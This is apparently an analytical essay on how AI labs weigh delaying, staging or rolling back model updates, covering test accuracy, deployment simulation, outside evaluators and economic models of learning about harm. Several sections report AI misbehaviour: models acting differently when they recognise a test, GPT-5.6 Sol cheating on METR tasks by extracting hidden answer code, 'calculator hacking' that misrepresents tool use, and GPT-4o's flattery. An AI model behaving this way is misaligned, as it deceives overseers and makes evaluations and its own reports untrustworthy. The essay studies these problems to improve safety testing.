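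OpenAI has not published an estimate of how much harm the April update did, so outsiders can't calculate r. The flattery affected the most people and mostly ended with the rollback. The harm that remained probably affected far fewer people, but some of them much more seriously. An average over all users could easily hide these serious cases.

A delay might not have helped. Another month of the same A/B test would probably have produced more evidence that users liked HH. OpenAI would have gained from waiting if it had used the time to finish its sycophancy test or had let the testers' doubts count against the launch.

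### Weights that nobody can recall

When a lab publishes a model's weights, it can no longer roll the model back. It can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it. It also can't monitor how people use the copies, so it may never learn of a fault it would have noticed within days on its own servers.

OpenAI postponed its open-weight model twice in 2025, the second time when release was planned for the following week. Somatirtha reports in *OpenAI Pulls Brakes on Open-Weight AI Model* that Altman said the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and gave no new date. Altman explained that nobody can recall weights after their release, and said this was new to OpenAI. Somatirtha also cites unnamed sources who said a recent research breakthrough contributed to the delay, so caution may not have been the only motive.

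OpenAI published the weights that August under the name gpt-oss. It first tested the model under adversarial fine-tuning, which means training it further as a malicious user might. This is a sensible test before an irreversible release, because a model's built-in refusals offer little protection if someone can train them away. The smaller of the two models needs only 16 GB of memory, so many people could try this.

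In the worked example, r is 1 if the lab releases the weights, and the option to wait a month is worth the full 41. If the lab could instead offer the same model only through its own servers, with an r of 0.05, shipping now would be worth 87.5, more than the 81 from waiting. The lab should therefore host the model today and hold back the weights, even though the chance of a fault is the same in both cases.

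Hosting a model first lets the lab learn from its use before publishing the weights, which can't be undone. The Chinese company Moonshot followed this order with Kimi K3 in July 2026, opening hosted access on the day of the announcement and publishing the weights eleven days later. It is unclear whether Moonshot used those days to look for faults.

### When a substitute is coming anyway

An irreversible release may still change very little. Commey considers a lab with a model useful for both attack and defence, such as one that finds flaws in software. Withholding it delays only the people who can't get something similar elsewhere. A state agency might steal the weights or use a foreign model, while volunteers who maintain free software may have no alternative. Withholding the model could then delay defenders for longer than the attackers the lab is worried about.

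The model gives each group a yearly rate, λ, at which it finds an adequate substitute, so the average wait is 1/λ years. If the lab releases the model now, the capability that a group gains by time t, compared with what it could expect to have anyway, is

q × e^(−λt)

The term q is how useful the model is to a group, and the rest of the expression is the chance that the group still has no substitute. In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, so after a year 39% of these attackers and 50% of defenders would still have none. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it adds more to the defenders' capability than to the attackers'.

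The result reverses with a rate of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, where release adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers as to the defenders. Opportunistic attackers lack the means to find a substitute, so they gain almost the full benefit of a public release.

Commey also works out how quickly sophisticated attackers must find substitutes before an open release becomes better than controlled access:

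λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

The discount rate, ρ, is 0.35 a year in the baseline. θ is how much worse release would be than controlled access if these attackers could never find a substitute, divided by the total harm they would do if they had the model permanently.

Suppose those two amounts are 50 and 100. Then θ is 0.5 and λ* is 0.35, so release is better if attackers would otherwise find a substitute within about 2.9 years on average. If release also causes a one-time loss of 30 because nobody can recall the weights, θ rises to 0.8 and λ* to 1.4. Release is then better only if attackers would otherwise find a substitute in less than nine months on average. If the one-time loss were 50 or more, release would never be better, however quickly attackers would find a substitute.

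The prospect of substitutes weakens the case for waiting but does not remove it. In the worked example, suppose that other models would cause 90% of the 500 loss anyway. Publishing the weights would then add only 50 of harm, so publishing today would be worth 85, compared with 81 for waiting. This reasoning applies to harm from what a model lets people do, but not to a fault peculiar to one update, such as HH's flattery, which a rival's model would not reproduce.

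Nobody has measured the rates that the argument depends on. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. But Commey points out that a model's score does not show how long a particular attacker needs to obtain the model and use it.

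In a fuller simulation, each of four policies was best under some assumptions. Permanent controlled access was best in 18% of 2,048 combinations of inputs. That share fell to 8% when Commey narrowed the range of inputs and rose to 32% when he widened it, so it can't be read as a probability.

Another of the four policies gives the model to selected defenders first and to everyone later. This creates a head start only if the defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If μ is the yearly rate at which defenders do so and τ is the length of the window in years, the chance of success is

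μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the attackers' rate. With the baseline's μ of 2.5, a one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time. With slow defenders (0.5) and fast attackers (4), it succeeds only 11% of the time, and extending it forever would raise that to just one in nine.

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking abilities and gave it to selected technology partners, as the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models that decision as a game. In that game, a public release gives attackers and defenders the new model at the same time, while early access leaves attackers one generation behind as defenders start to distribute fixes. In both analyses, the value of the delay depends on how much defenders accomplish during it.

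None of Commey's four policies lets the lab learn something and then decide. Controlled access is permanent, and the window ends on a date fixed at the start. The model therefore leaves out quasi-option value, and probably understates the value of holding back for a lab whose tests could still change its decision.

### Cheap patches and costly pivots

Most updates are harder to reverse than a prompt change but less final than publishing weights. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) uses real options to explain why AI companies seem to alternate between quiet periods, runs of small changes and an occasional large one. In its model, a company can make a *patch*, such as fine-tuning or a bug fix, which is cheap and reversible, or a *pivot*, such as a new base model, which costs more and is harder to reverse.

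The company privately observes the state of its product, a single number that combines technical quality and reputation and drifts at random. The public learns about that state only through the noisy test results the company publishes. Each patch or pivot has a fixed cost, so the company waits until the state reaches one of two *triggers*. At the lower trigger it patches the product, which moves the state to one target, and at the upper trigger it pivots, which moves the state to another.

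At each trigger, the company is indifferent between acting and waiting. For example, if a patch costs 5 and the product will be worth 60 afterwards, the company patches when the product's value has fallen to 55. If patches and pivots cost more, the company tolerates more drift and makes larger changes when it acts.

Buhai's company waits to avoid a fixed cost that it may not need to pay yet. Unlike the lab in the worked example, it has no hidden fault to look for. His equations also imply that a patch and a pivot leave the company equally well off after costs, so the equations do little to explain why it would choose a patch at one trigger and a pivot at the other.

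In the model, a buyer adopts the product once the public's estimate of its state is high enough, and the company can stop publishing results for a short, announced period. Buhai shows that such pauses around the triggers rule out outcomes in which the company chooses at random between making a change and waiting.

Reversibility matters in this model mainly when a company has debts. If it defaults, its new owner may have to pay to put the product into the right state. Buhai proves that the value lost because of debt can't exceed the expected cost of the most expensive such change, discounted to the present. If a new owner can patch the product for free, debt shouldn't affect when the company patches it, though it may affect when the company pivots.

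That idea of reversibility is much narrower than residual loss. It measures the burden a change would place on the next owner and leaves out what users can't recover. The April update to GPT-4o would count as a patch, since it was a round of fine-tuning, and OpenAI expected it to be too subtle to need an announcement.

Buhai derives five predictions and specifies what would count against each.

| Prediction | Evidence against it |
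|---|---|
| Companies publish fewer and less varied results just before a major release, then more at the release | Publication stays level or rises beforehand |
| Published performance clusters at one level after patches and another after major releases | Results form a single cluster |
| Debt does not affect the timing of patches where changes are easy to reverse | Debt shifts patch timing even there |
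| Patches become more frequent after a major release, but not before it | Patches bunch equally on both sides |
| A deeper silence before a release leads to a sharper jump in adoption | Adoption looks the same however deep the silence |

The evidence would come from companies' own publications, such as release notes, evaluation reports and safety bulletins. Buhai sets out the statistical methods but leaves the data collection and estimation to later work, and no one else appears to have published a test. Any test will require sorting real updates into patches and pivots, and Buhai lists misclassification among the main threats to the results.

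## Information: when more evaluation is worth waiting for

Postponing an update helps only if the lab learns something in the meantime that could change its decision. The worked example so far assumes that a month of tests is always accurate, but real tests miss some faults and fail some sound updates.

### A test that makes mistakes

Suppose the month's tests catch a fault with probability s. They also wrongly block 5% of sound updates, which the lab then drops for good. If the lab ships whatever passes, waiting is worth

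0.9 × 0.95 × 90 − 0.1 × (1 − s) × 500 = 26.95 + 50s

The first term is the benefit of the sound updates that pass, and the second is the harm from the faulty ones that also pass. If s is 0.5, waiting is worth about 52, still more than the 40 from shipping now. If s is below 0.26, the lab should ship at once.

A test that misses half of all faults is useful here because its result can change the lab's decision. Failing the test raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 53%, so the lab should drop the update. The lab should ship an update that passes, since its chance of a fault falls to 5.5%. If s were below about 0.08, even an update that failed would be worth shipping, and the lab would gain nothing by waiting a month for the result.

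Speed matters almost as much as accuracy. Cutting the same tests from a month to one night would make them worth running even if they caught only 10% of faults. A lab with a mediocre test may therefore gain more by making it faster than by waiting for its results.

A lab that can roll back needs a better test to justify waiting. Rollback reduces the harm of any fault to 500r, where r is the fraction of the loss that remains, so the test has less harm to prevent. Waiting is then better only if r × s is above about 0.26, where s is the share of faults the test catches. When r is 0.5, the test must catch at least 52% of faults. When r is 0.2, even a test that catches every fault doesn't justify waiting a month.

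### How many conversations rule out a rare fault

Some faults are so rare that a test can easily miss them by chance. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 100,000. If staff read 100,000 test conversations, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains dangerous advice.

To rule out a fault of frequency p with 95% confidence, staff need enough clean conversations that a fault this common would have stayed hidden only 5% of the time:

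(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p

To be 95% confident that a fault occurs in fewer than one in 100,000 conversations, staff need about 300,000 conversations without a failure. If one failure turns up, the number rises to about 474,000. Comparing two versions takes far more conversations. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an update has doubled the rate from one to two in 100,000, staff need about 2.4 million conversations with each version.

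Such a rare fault can still affect many people. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025 had only one conversation a week, a fault that occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations would have appeared 5,000 times a week.

The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that the graders recognise every failure. If the graders recognise only half, staff need 600,000 conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such allowances limit what a sample can rule out. The OpenAI team looked for new kinds of misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.4. They assumed that their automated audit would find any kind that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten kinds. On those assumptions, a sample of about 700,000 items from real use could rule out only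 behaviours more common than about one in 35,000.

Computers can generate many test conversations at once, so a large sample need not cause a long delay. But no practical sample is large enough to catch the rarest failures reliably. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a test of one million. Staff have to look for such failures deliberately, for example by trying to provoke them.

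### When to stop testing

A lab can decide how much testing to do as the results come in. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed *sequential testing*, in which inspectors check the evidence after every observation and stop as soon as it is strong enough to decide either way.

For example, suppose staff want to know whether a failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations or once in 100,000, and will accept a 5% chance of error in each direction. Under Wald's rule, they can settle on the lower rate after about 33,000 conversations without a failure. Each failure offsets about 26,000 failure-free conversations. They can settle on the higher rate if they find two failures within the first 18,000 or so conversations. No other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

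A lab can use Wald's rule to judge when the evidence is strong enough, but it also has to decide whether the next batch of evidence is worth the delay. Suppose the lab in the worked example can run several month-long tests in a row. Each test catches half of the remaining faults, blocks 5% of sound updates and reduces the benefit by another 10.

| Months of testing | Chance of a fault if the update passes | Expected value |
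|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 40.0 |
| 1 | 5.5% | 52.0 |
| 2 | 3.0% | 52.5 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 47.8 |

If the first month of evaluation finds no fault, a second would prevent 13.8 units of expected harm and cause 13.2 units of losses from delay and false alarms, so the lab should continue, though only by a narrow margin. If the second month also finds no fault, a third would prevent only 7.5 units of harm and cause 13.1 units of losses, so the lab should ship the update, even though a 3% chance of a fault remains.

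The table assumes that each month's test can catch faults the last one missed. If staff rerun the same questions, they will mostly find the same faults again, and the second month is worth much less. A lab that extends its testing should therefore change the test. For example, longer runs of the same A/B test would not have revealed the flattery in the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

### How well tests predict behaviour in use

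The value of waiting depends on s, for which no lab publishes a figure. Williams and colleagues come closest, because they used unreleased models' answers to forecast how the models would behave after release, then compared those forecasts with what the models did.

*Deployment simulation* starts with real conversations from the current version, with identifying details removed. Staff delete the model's last reply and have the candidate version write a new one. Another model then grades the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about having used a tool. After release, the same grader checks real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

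Williams and colleagues compared the simulation method with OpenAI's usual "Challenging Prompts" test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covers nine kinds of disallowed content over three changes of model. In 13 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while the usual test did so in seven, about as many as expected by chance.

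The detailed results also allow a rough estimate of s. Eight of the 13 changes were increases, the kind a lab most wants to catch before release. Simulation predicted seven of them, which would put s at about 0.9, and the usual test predicted five, which would put it at about 0.6. Both estimates are well above 0.26, but they rest on only eight cases, all involving familiar kinds of misbehaviour for which OpenAI already had a grader. A test will usually do worse on a fault that nobody has thought of.

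Simulation missed only one increase, a large one in sexual content, which rose from 53 to 89 cases per 100,000 replies when GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1. Both methods had predicted a fall. The usual test also recorded no extremist-content failures for any of the four models, although the real rate ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000.

Exact rates were harder to forecast. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, but the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. That forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers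 may be able to reduce.

For GPT-5.4, simulation was no better overall than simply forecasting that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. This was the fairest test because the team finalised its forecasts before looking at the outcomes, though after the model's release. Many rates had changed little, so the no-change forecast was hard to beat. Simulation was closer than that forecast for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A lab therefore gains little from this kind of test unless an update changes behaviour substantially, and it may not know in advance whether the update will.

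Simulation is better at finding a new problem than at measuring it. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released without running the simulation first. When the team later simulated the release, the automated audit found the behaviour, though this is a single case and the fault was fairly common.

The tests also have gaps in coverage. The study of ChatGPT excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files, and it simulated only a single reply, so it could not show how a model and a user influence each other over weeks. Even a perfect forecast would go out of date. The rate of the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during a model's deployment than between models, partly because OpenAI kept changing the system prompt and other parts of the product.

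### Models that recognise a test

A test is also less informative if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as real use or evaluations. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each set of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Most of the tests were recognizable from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py".

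There are signs that models sometimes change their behaviour when they recognise a test, though recognising one doesn't mean they will. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to remark that it was being tested. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave when a test gave it a tempting opportunity. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 voiced awareness of being tested in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation, though models may also notice a test without saying so.

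If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, running 300,000 tests of the same kind will only measure its behaviour under test very precisely. Realistic tests help more because the model is less likely to recognise them. GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.1% of simulated conversations as evaluations, almost the same rate as for real ones. A lab therefore has a much better reason to wait a month if it is building a realistic test than if it is repeating its old ones.

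### What outside evaluators can do in a week

Labs often ask independent organisations to test a model before release, since outsiders may notice what the lab's own staff overlook. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that these evaluators usually get days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the specific model, fix those that don't work and run them again, so they are less likely to miss a dangerous ability.

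*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects the testing periods that labs and evaluators have disclosed. An AI model did most of the research, with spot checks, and many releases have no published figure. METR, an independent organisation that tests frontier models, spent three weeks on GPT-5 in 2025. The AI Security Institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most of the serious risks it covers.

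Apollo gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes what appears to be the same case, reporting that an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. A longer delay might have given the lab evidence it did not have, although nobody can know whether that evidence would have changed the release.

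Extra time would have helped less with GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested before its release. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, if it discarded those attempts.

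METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, it still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Another month with the same tasks would not have produced a robust measurement, because METR needed tasks that are harder to cheat on. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

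Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, and raises the question of how to make the results useful. In the worked example, a result is useful if it would lead the lab to hold back the update. If the launch date is fixed, an outside test that ends the day before has almost no value for that decision, however good the test is.

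### Two models of how people learn about harm

A lab can gather all the evidence discussed so far while the public stays on the current version. Economists disagree about how much of the relevant evidence a lab can gather this way, so they give opposite advice about how quickly to update.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider an economy that can switch, one sector at a time, to a new technology such as generative AI. The technology makes output grow faster, but it may cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether the disaster will happen. As long as it does not, people become more confident, according to the equation

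dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Here μ is the current estimate of the chance that the technology is disastrous, and λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would occur if the technology is disastrous. With their figures, μ starts at 20%, and a disastrous technology would take an average of 20 years to cause a disaster. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%.

The equation does not include the number of sectors that use the technology, so society learns equally fast whether everyone adopts it or no one does. Holding back therefore reduces output somewhat but does not slow learning. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should be gradual, and in their example it takes about 40 years to complete. If the technology improves faster, adoption should take almost 60 years, because more capable technology does more damage in a disaster and because a short delay matters little compared with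 the growth still to come. The second reason does not apply to most model updates, which a successor may replace within months.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that learning about harm depends on adoption. His model has two periods, and x is the share of possible users who adopt the technology in the first. If the technology is harmful, the chance that anyone finds out in that period is also x, rising from zero with no users to certainty when everyone adopts it.

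Let b be the benefit of full adoption in one period, d the damage if the technology is harmful, and δ the weight on the second period compared with the first. If people can stop using the technology once they discover the harm, full adoption is worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The third is the benefit of continuing in the second if no harm has appeared. Adoption is worthwhile if the total is positive, which means that μ must be below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). (Gans's manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, but his own payoff formula gives a plus.)

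Suppose the figures in the worked example describe a single month of use, so a sound update yields 100 a month and a faulty one loses 500. If the chance of a fault is 20%, the first month has an expected value of −20, and a lab that considered only that month would drop the update. But if any fault would show up during that month, the lab can then withdraw a faulty update and keep a sound one, which adds an expected 80 in the second month. Shipping is therefore worth 60 in total. If the lab cares equally about both months, it should ship whenever the chance of a fault is below about 29%. Without the chance to learn, the limit would be about 17%.

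Gans compares four cases with what a planner would do if no learning were possible. An "optimistic" planner would adopt the technology on the current evidence, and a "pessimistic" planner would not.

| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
| Through tests or time | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

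The two models therefore differ more in where evidence comes from than in how to reason about it. Both support some restraint if adoption is irreversible and the planner is optimistic. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, and suggest that later work study trying the technology in a few sectors.

### Which faults show up only in use

For AI updates, the better assumption depends on the kind of fault. If a new model makes more arithmetic mistakes or writes insecure code, staff can find out by testing it. Deploying the model adds little except a larger sample. Gans calls this "lab learning", and it is close to what Acemoglu and Lensman assume, except that the lab learns very little by waiting unless someone runs the tests.

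Familiar misbehaviour in ordinary conversations used to be much harder to measure before release. Deployment simulation now lets developers measure some of it in the lab, so better tests can change what they can learn before release and what they can learn only from deployment.

Gans's assumption fits best when harm depends on how people respond to the system. He notes that a lab can measure the direct effects of a social media algorithm but may miss how it changes behaviour once everyone uses it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* adds that misinformation and disruption to education are hard to assess without real use. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is another such harm. A month of internal tests can't show how a year of flattery from a model affects people, even if the tests detect the flattery.

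Dependence is also hard to reverse, as the reaction to GPT-4o's removal showed, so it belongs in the right-hand column of the table. For an update that looks good on the current evidence, Gans's model then implies some restraint in the first period.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) point out in *Technology Speed Limits* that a side effect may become visible only after a technology has been used at a given scale for long enough. Giving an update to ten times as many people does not reveal in five weeks an effect that takes a year to appear. The paper combines learning from use and learning over time in one model, and derives from it an adjustable limit on how fast a technology may spread.

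Gans's model probably overstates how many users a lab needs in order to learn. It assumes that giving an update to 1% of users reveals a fault only 1% of the time. But 1% of 500 million users is 5 million people. If each has one conversation, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations will appear about 50 times. Whether anyone notices depends on the lab's monitoring, but exposing the other 99% is unlikely to be the best way to find out. The need to learn from use is therefore a good reason to release an update to some users, but a much weaker reason to release it to everyone.

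### The case for learning from users

*Iterative deployment* means releasing systems early and often, and using what happens to improve the next one. The strongest argument for it concerns safety as well as speed. Some faults appear only in use, so a lab can't find them by testing longer before release. If it delays, it will still encounter them later, perhaps in a more capable model with more users. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, argues for small-scale experiments that identify harms early enough to limit the damage.

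Real use also improves later tests. When Williams and colleagues repeated their simulations with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, instead of OpenAI's recent data, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. A lab that released nothing for a year would have to test its next model on outdated conversations, and should lower its estimate of s accordingly. Withholding one update harms later tests much less, because people keep using the current version and supplying new conversations.

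The main objection is that the lab learns while users bear much of the risk. Someone who follows bad advice in the first month gains nothing from the safer version released in the second. The expected value of 60 in the example above is positive even though the first month's users can expect to lose, because it adds their losses to other people's gains.

A lab that counts only its own losses will also experiment far too readily. Suppose, as before, that users and other outsiders bear 400 of the 500 loss. The lab should ship to learn only if the chance of a fault is below 29%, given all the losses, but it would ship at up to 67% if it counted only its own 100. Acemoglu and Lensman find the same bias in their model, where companies that ignore part of the damage adopt the technology too early. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, likewise find that an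 unregulated market is unlikely to limit AI's risks as well as society would want.

A lack of bad news can make this worse. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) describes "weak optimism", in which a developer grows confident enough to continue while the public, with the same evidence, would prefer to stop. A month without reports of harm is only weak evidence of safety if users don't recognise the harm or can't easily report it.

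A lab sometimes has to learn from users, because some faults can't be found any other way. But it should first use whatever tests can reveal the fault without exposing anyone to it. If it then needs real use, it can ask for volunteers and tell them what it is unsure about. Volunteers can accept a risk only for themselves, though, and a chatbot's bad advice may also harm their family or friends.

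## Staged release and continuous deployment

In a *staged release*, a lab gives an update to a small or selected group first and widens access as evidence arrives. This lets the lab look for faults that only real use can reveal before everyone has the update.

### One per cent for a month

In the worked example, suppose internal tests can't find the fault but a month of real use can. Shipping to everyone today is worth 40, while holding the update back for a month is worth only 31 because the lab learns nothing during that month. The lab could instead give the update to 1% of users, chosen at random, and decide about the rest after a month.

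If the update is sound, the 1% get their share of the benefit at once and the other 99% get theirs a month late, for a total of 1 + 0.99 × 90 = 90.1. If it is faulty, the 1% suffer their share of the 500, which is 5, and nobody else receives the update. The staged release is therefore worth

0.9 × 90.1 − 0.1 × 5 = 80.6

That is about twice the value of shipping to everyone, and only 0.4 less than the value of a month of perfect tests that expose nobody. If x is the share of users who get the update first, the value is 81 − 41x. Each additional percentage point of users lowers the value by 0.41, so the first group should be no larger than needed to reveal the fault.

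The calculation assumes that harm is proportional to the number of users, that the fault appears within the month, and that staff notice it. A rare fault may not appear in a small group. Suppose a service has a million users, the fault harms one user in 10,000 over the month, and staff need to see only one case to recognise it.

| Share of users who go first | Chance that the fault appears | Value of the staged release |
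|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 62.4 |
| 2% | 86% | 73.5 |
| 5% | 99% | 78.6 |
| 10% | Almost 100% | 76.9 |

For a service with one million users, the best first group is about 5% of them, or 50,000 people. A service with 500 million users could form a group of that size from 0.01% of its users, so the largest labs can run staged releases that initially expose a very small share of their users to the update.

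Staff may also fail to recognise a fault that does appear. If they catch a share s of faults during a 1% release, its value is 31.1 + 49.5s. The 1% release is better than shipping to everyone if s is above 0.18.

Many faults show up in far less than a month. If one day is enough to reveal them, most users lose almost nothing from the delay, and the staged release is worth 89.2. Shipping to everyone and relying on a rollback would be better only if the residual loss were below about 2% of the harm.

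### How software companies release changes

Many software companies already practice *continuous deployment*, in which programmers release each small change as soon as it is ready instead of saving changes up for one large release. *Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA* (Savor, Douglas and colleagues, 2016) describes the practice at the social network and at OANDA, a currency-trading company with about 80 programmers. The average Facebook programmer released 3.5 updates a week, and half of the updates changed no more than about 33 lines of code. When a small update breaks something, engineers have few possible causes to check.

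In a *canary release*, engineers release a change to a small share of users or machines first, such as 1% of customers in one region. They raise the share as they grow more confident and cut it to zero if they see a problem. They can also put a new feature behind a *feature flag*, a switch that turns it on or off for chosen users while the software is running. If the feature fails, they can turn it off without changing anything else. When a flag isn't enough, automated tools can restore the whole earlier version. Some teams also set an *error budget*, an agreed amount of failure after which they stop shipping changes.

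Some of these methods use real activity without putting users at much risk. In shadow testing, engineers copy live traffic to machines running the new version and compare its output with the old version's, much as OpenAI does when it simulates deployment. OANDA tried new software first on a demonstration site where customers trade with virtual money. The site had far more users than the real-money system, and a fault there cost them no money. A chatbot has no obvious equivalent, because people may act on its advice even if they know they are using a trial version.

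Companies differ widely in how often they release software. *The Top 10 Adages in Continuous Deployment* (Parnin, Helms and colleagues, 2017) describes a meeting of large software firms whose release rates ranged from 1,000 times a day to once or twice a year. Facebook moved further towards small releases as it grew. By 2016 its weekly release sometimes contained 10,000 changes, which Facebook considered too much manual work to sustain. It switched to releasing tens to hundreds of changes every few hours, which made them easier to roll back, according to InfoQ (2017).

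### Whether frequent releases cause more failures

Savor and colleagues examined more than a million code changes at Facebook between 2008 and 2014, while its programming staff grew twentyfold. They compared the number of releases each month with the number of failures that employees recorded. Each additional 10,000 releases was associated with about four more critical failures, 13 more medium-priority ones and 61 more low-priority ones. Facebook could therefore release much more often with few additional serious failures. But quality did fall when output surged in 2009 and 2010, and Facebook gave up some speed to restore it.

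OANDA updated its trading system continuously, but it also supplied the system to several large banks that did not allow continuous updates. Waiting made later releases to these banks riskier because each one combined thousands of changes. Each release needed much more testing, and engineers found it harder to trace failures to their causes. Bugs that annoyed the banks' customers also went unfixed for months.

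But OANDA also had a failure that cost it a large sum within seconds. Its automated tests had found the bug, but staff had ignored the result because the tests raised so many false alarms. Senior managers wanted more layers of approval and a separate testing team. The engineers persuaded them to improve the automated tests instead and to make the results part of each release decision.

The paper covers only two companies, and several of its authors worked at them. OANDA kept no database of failures, so Savor and colleagues counted a second release within 48 hours as a sign that the first had gone badly wrong. They say they can only hypothesise about causes. Facebook's skilled staff and heavy investment in tools may explain the result better than its pace of releases does.

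DORA, a research programme that joined Google Cloud in 2018, grew out of surveys begun in 2013 that covered many companies. According to Gene Kim, who worked on the early research, it suggested that reliable software required smaller and far more frequent releases. DORA now measures *throughput*, which includes how often a team releases and how quickly it recovers from a failed release. It also measures *instability*, which covers releases that need immediate repair and unplanned releases made because of an incident.

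DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology workers. AI use was associated with higher throughput, the reverse of the previous year's result, but also with more instability. Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability to a larger volume of changes at companies that lack strong automated tests and quick feedback. On this account, frequent release is safe only when a company can check and reverse changes as fast as it makes them.

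The 2025 report is the latest annual edition. DORA announced that it would not run the survey in 2026 (Circei, 2026, *DORA Is Pausing the Survey*). In April 2026, it published a report on the financial return from AI-assisted programming. DORA (2026) forecasts that most organisations will go through a temporary period of instability and lower productivity after adopting AI. It describes the report's financial calculations as highly uncertain, according to InfoQ (2026).

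The volume of changes has since grown quickly. Spotify's monthly code changes more than doubled as its programmers used AI, and the company revised its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity in response (InfoQ, *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development*, 2026). Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day by September, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (Coelho, 2026). Most such changes don't touch a model's weights, but faster programming can still affect how a model behaves. The bug that made Claude Code clear its old reasoning, for example, was in ordinary software.

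DORA's surveys cannot show that releasing more often makes software more stable. Good teams may release often because their software rarely breaks. A passage quoted by RedMonk shows that the AI results have the same weakness, since they compare what otherwise similar people report about their work. DORA also counts a release as failed only if someone has to intervene immediately. A release that slowly made a chatbot's users more dependent on it would not count as a failure, and one that caused a brief outage would count as much as one that injured someone.

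### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

One of the largest computer failures on record began when CrowdStrike released an update without staging it. Its security software, Falcon, runs on customers' computers. The company released new versions in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent smaller updates to all customers at once. These told Falcon what suspicious activity to look for, and the company treated them as configuration data rather than code.

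At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out an update of the second kind that crashed Windows. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a feature added that February was defined as having 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. The tests accepted any value for the last input, so the program never read it. The software that checked each update also treated all 21 inputs as present. The July update was the first to require a specific value for the last input. When the program tried to read that input, it read past the end of the list and the computer crashed.

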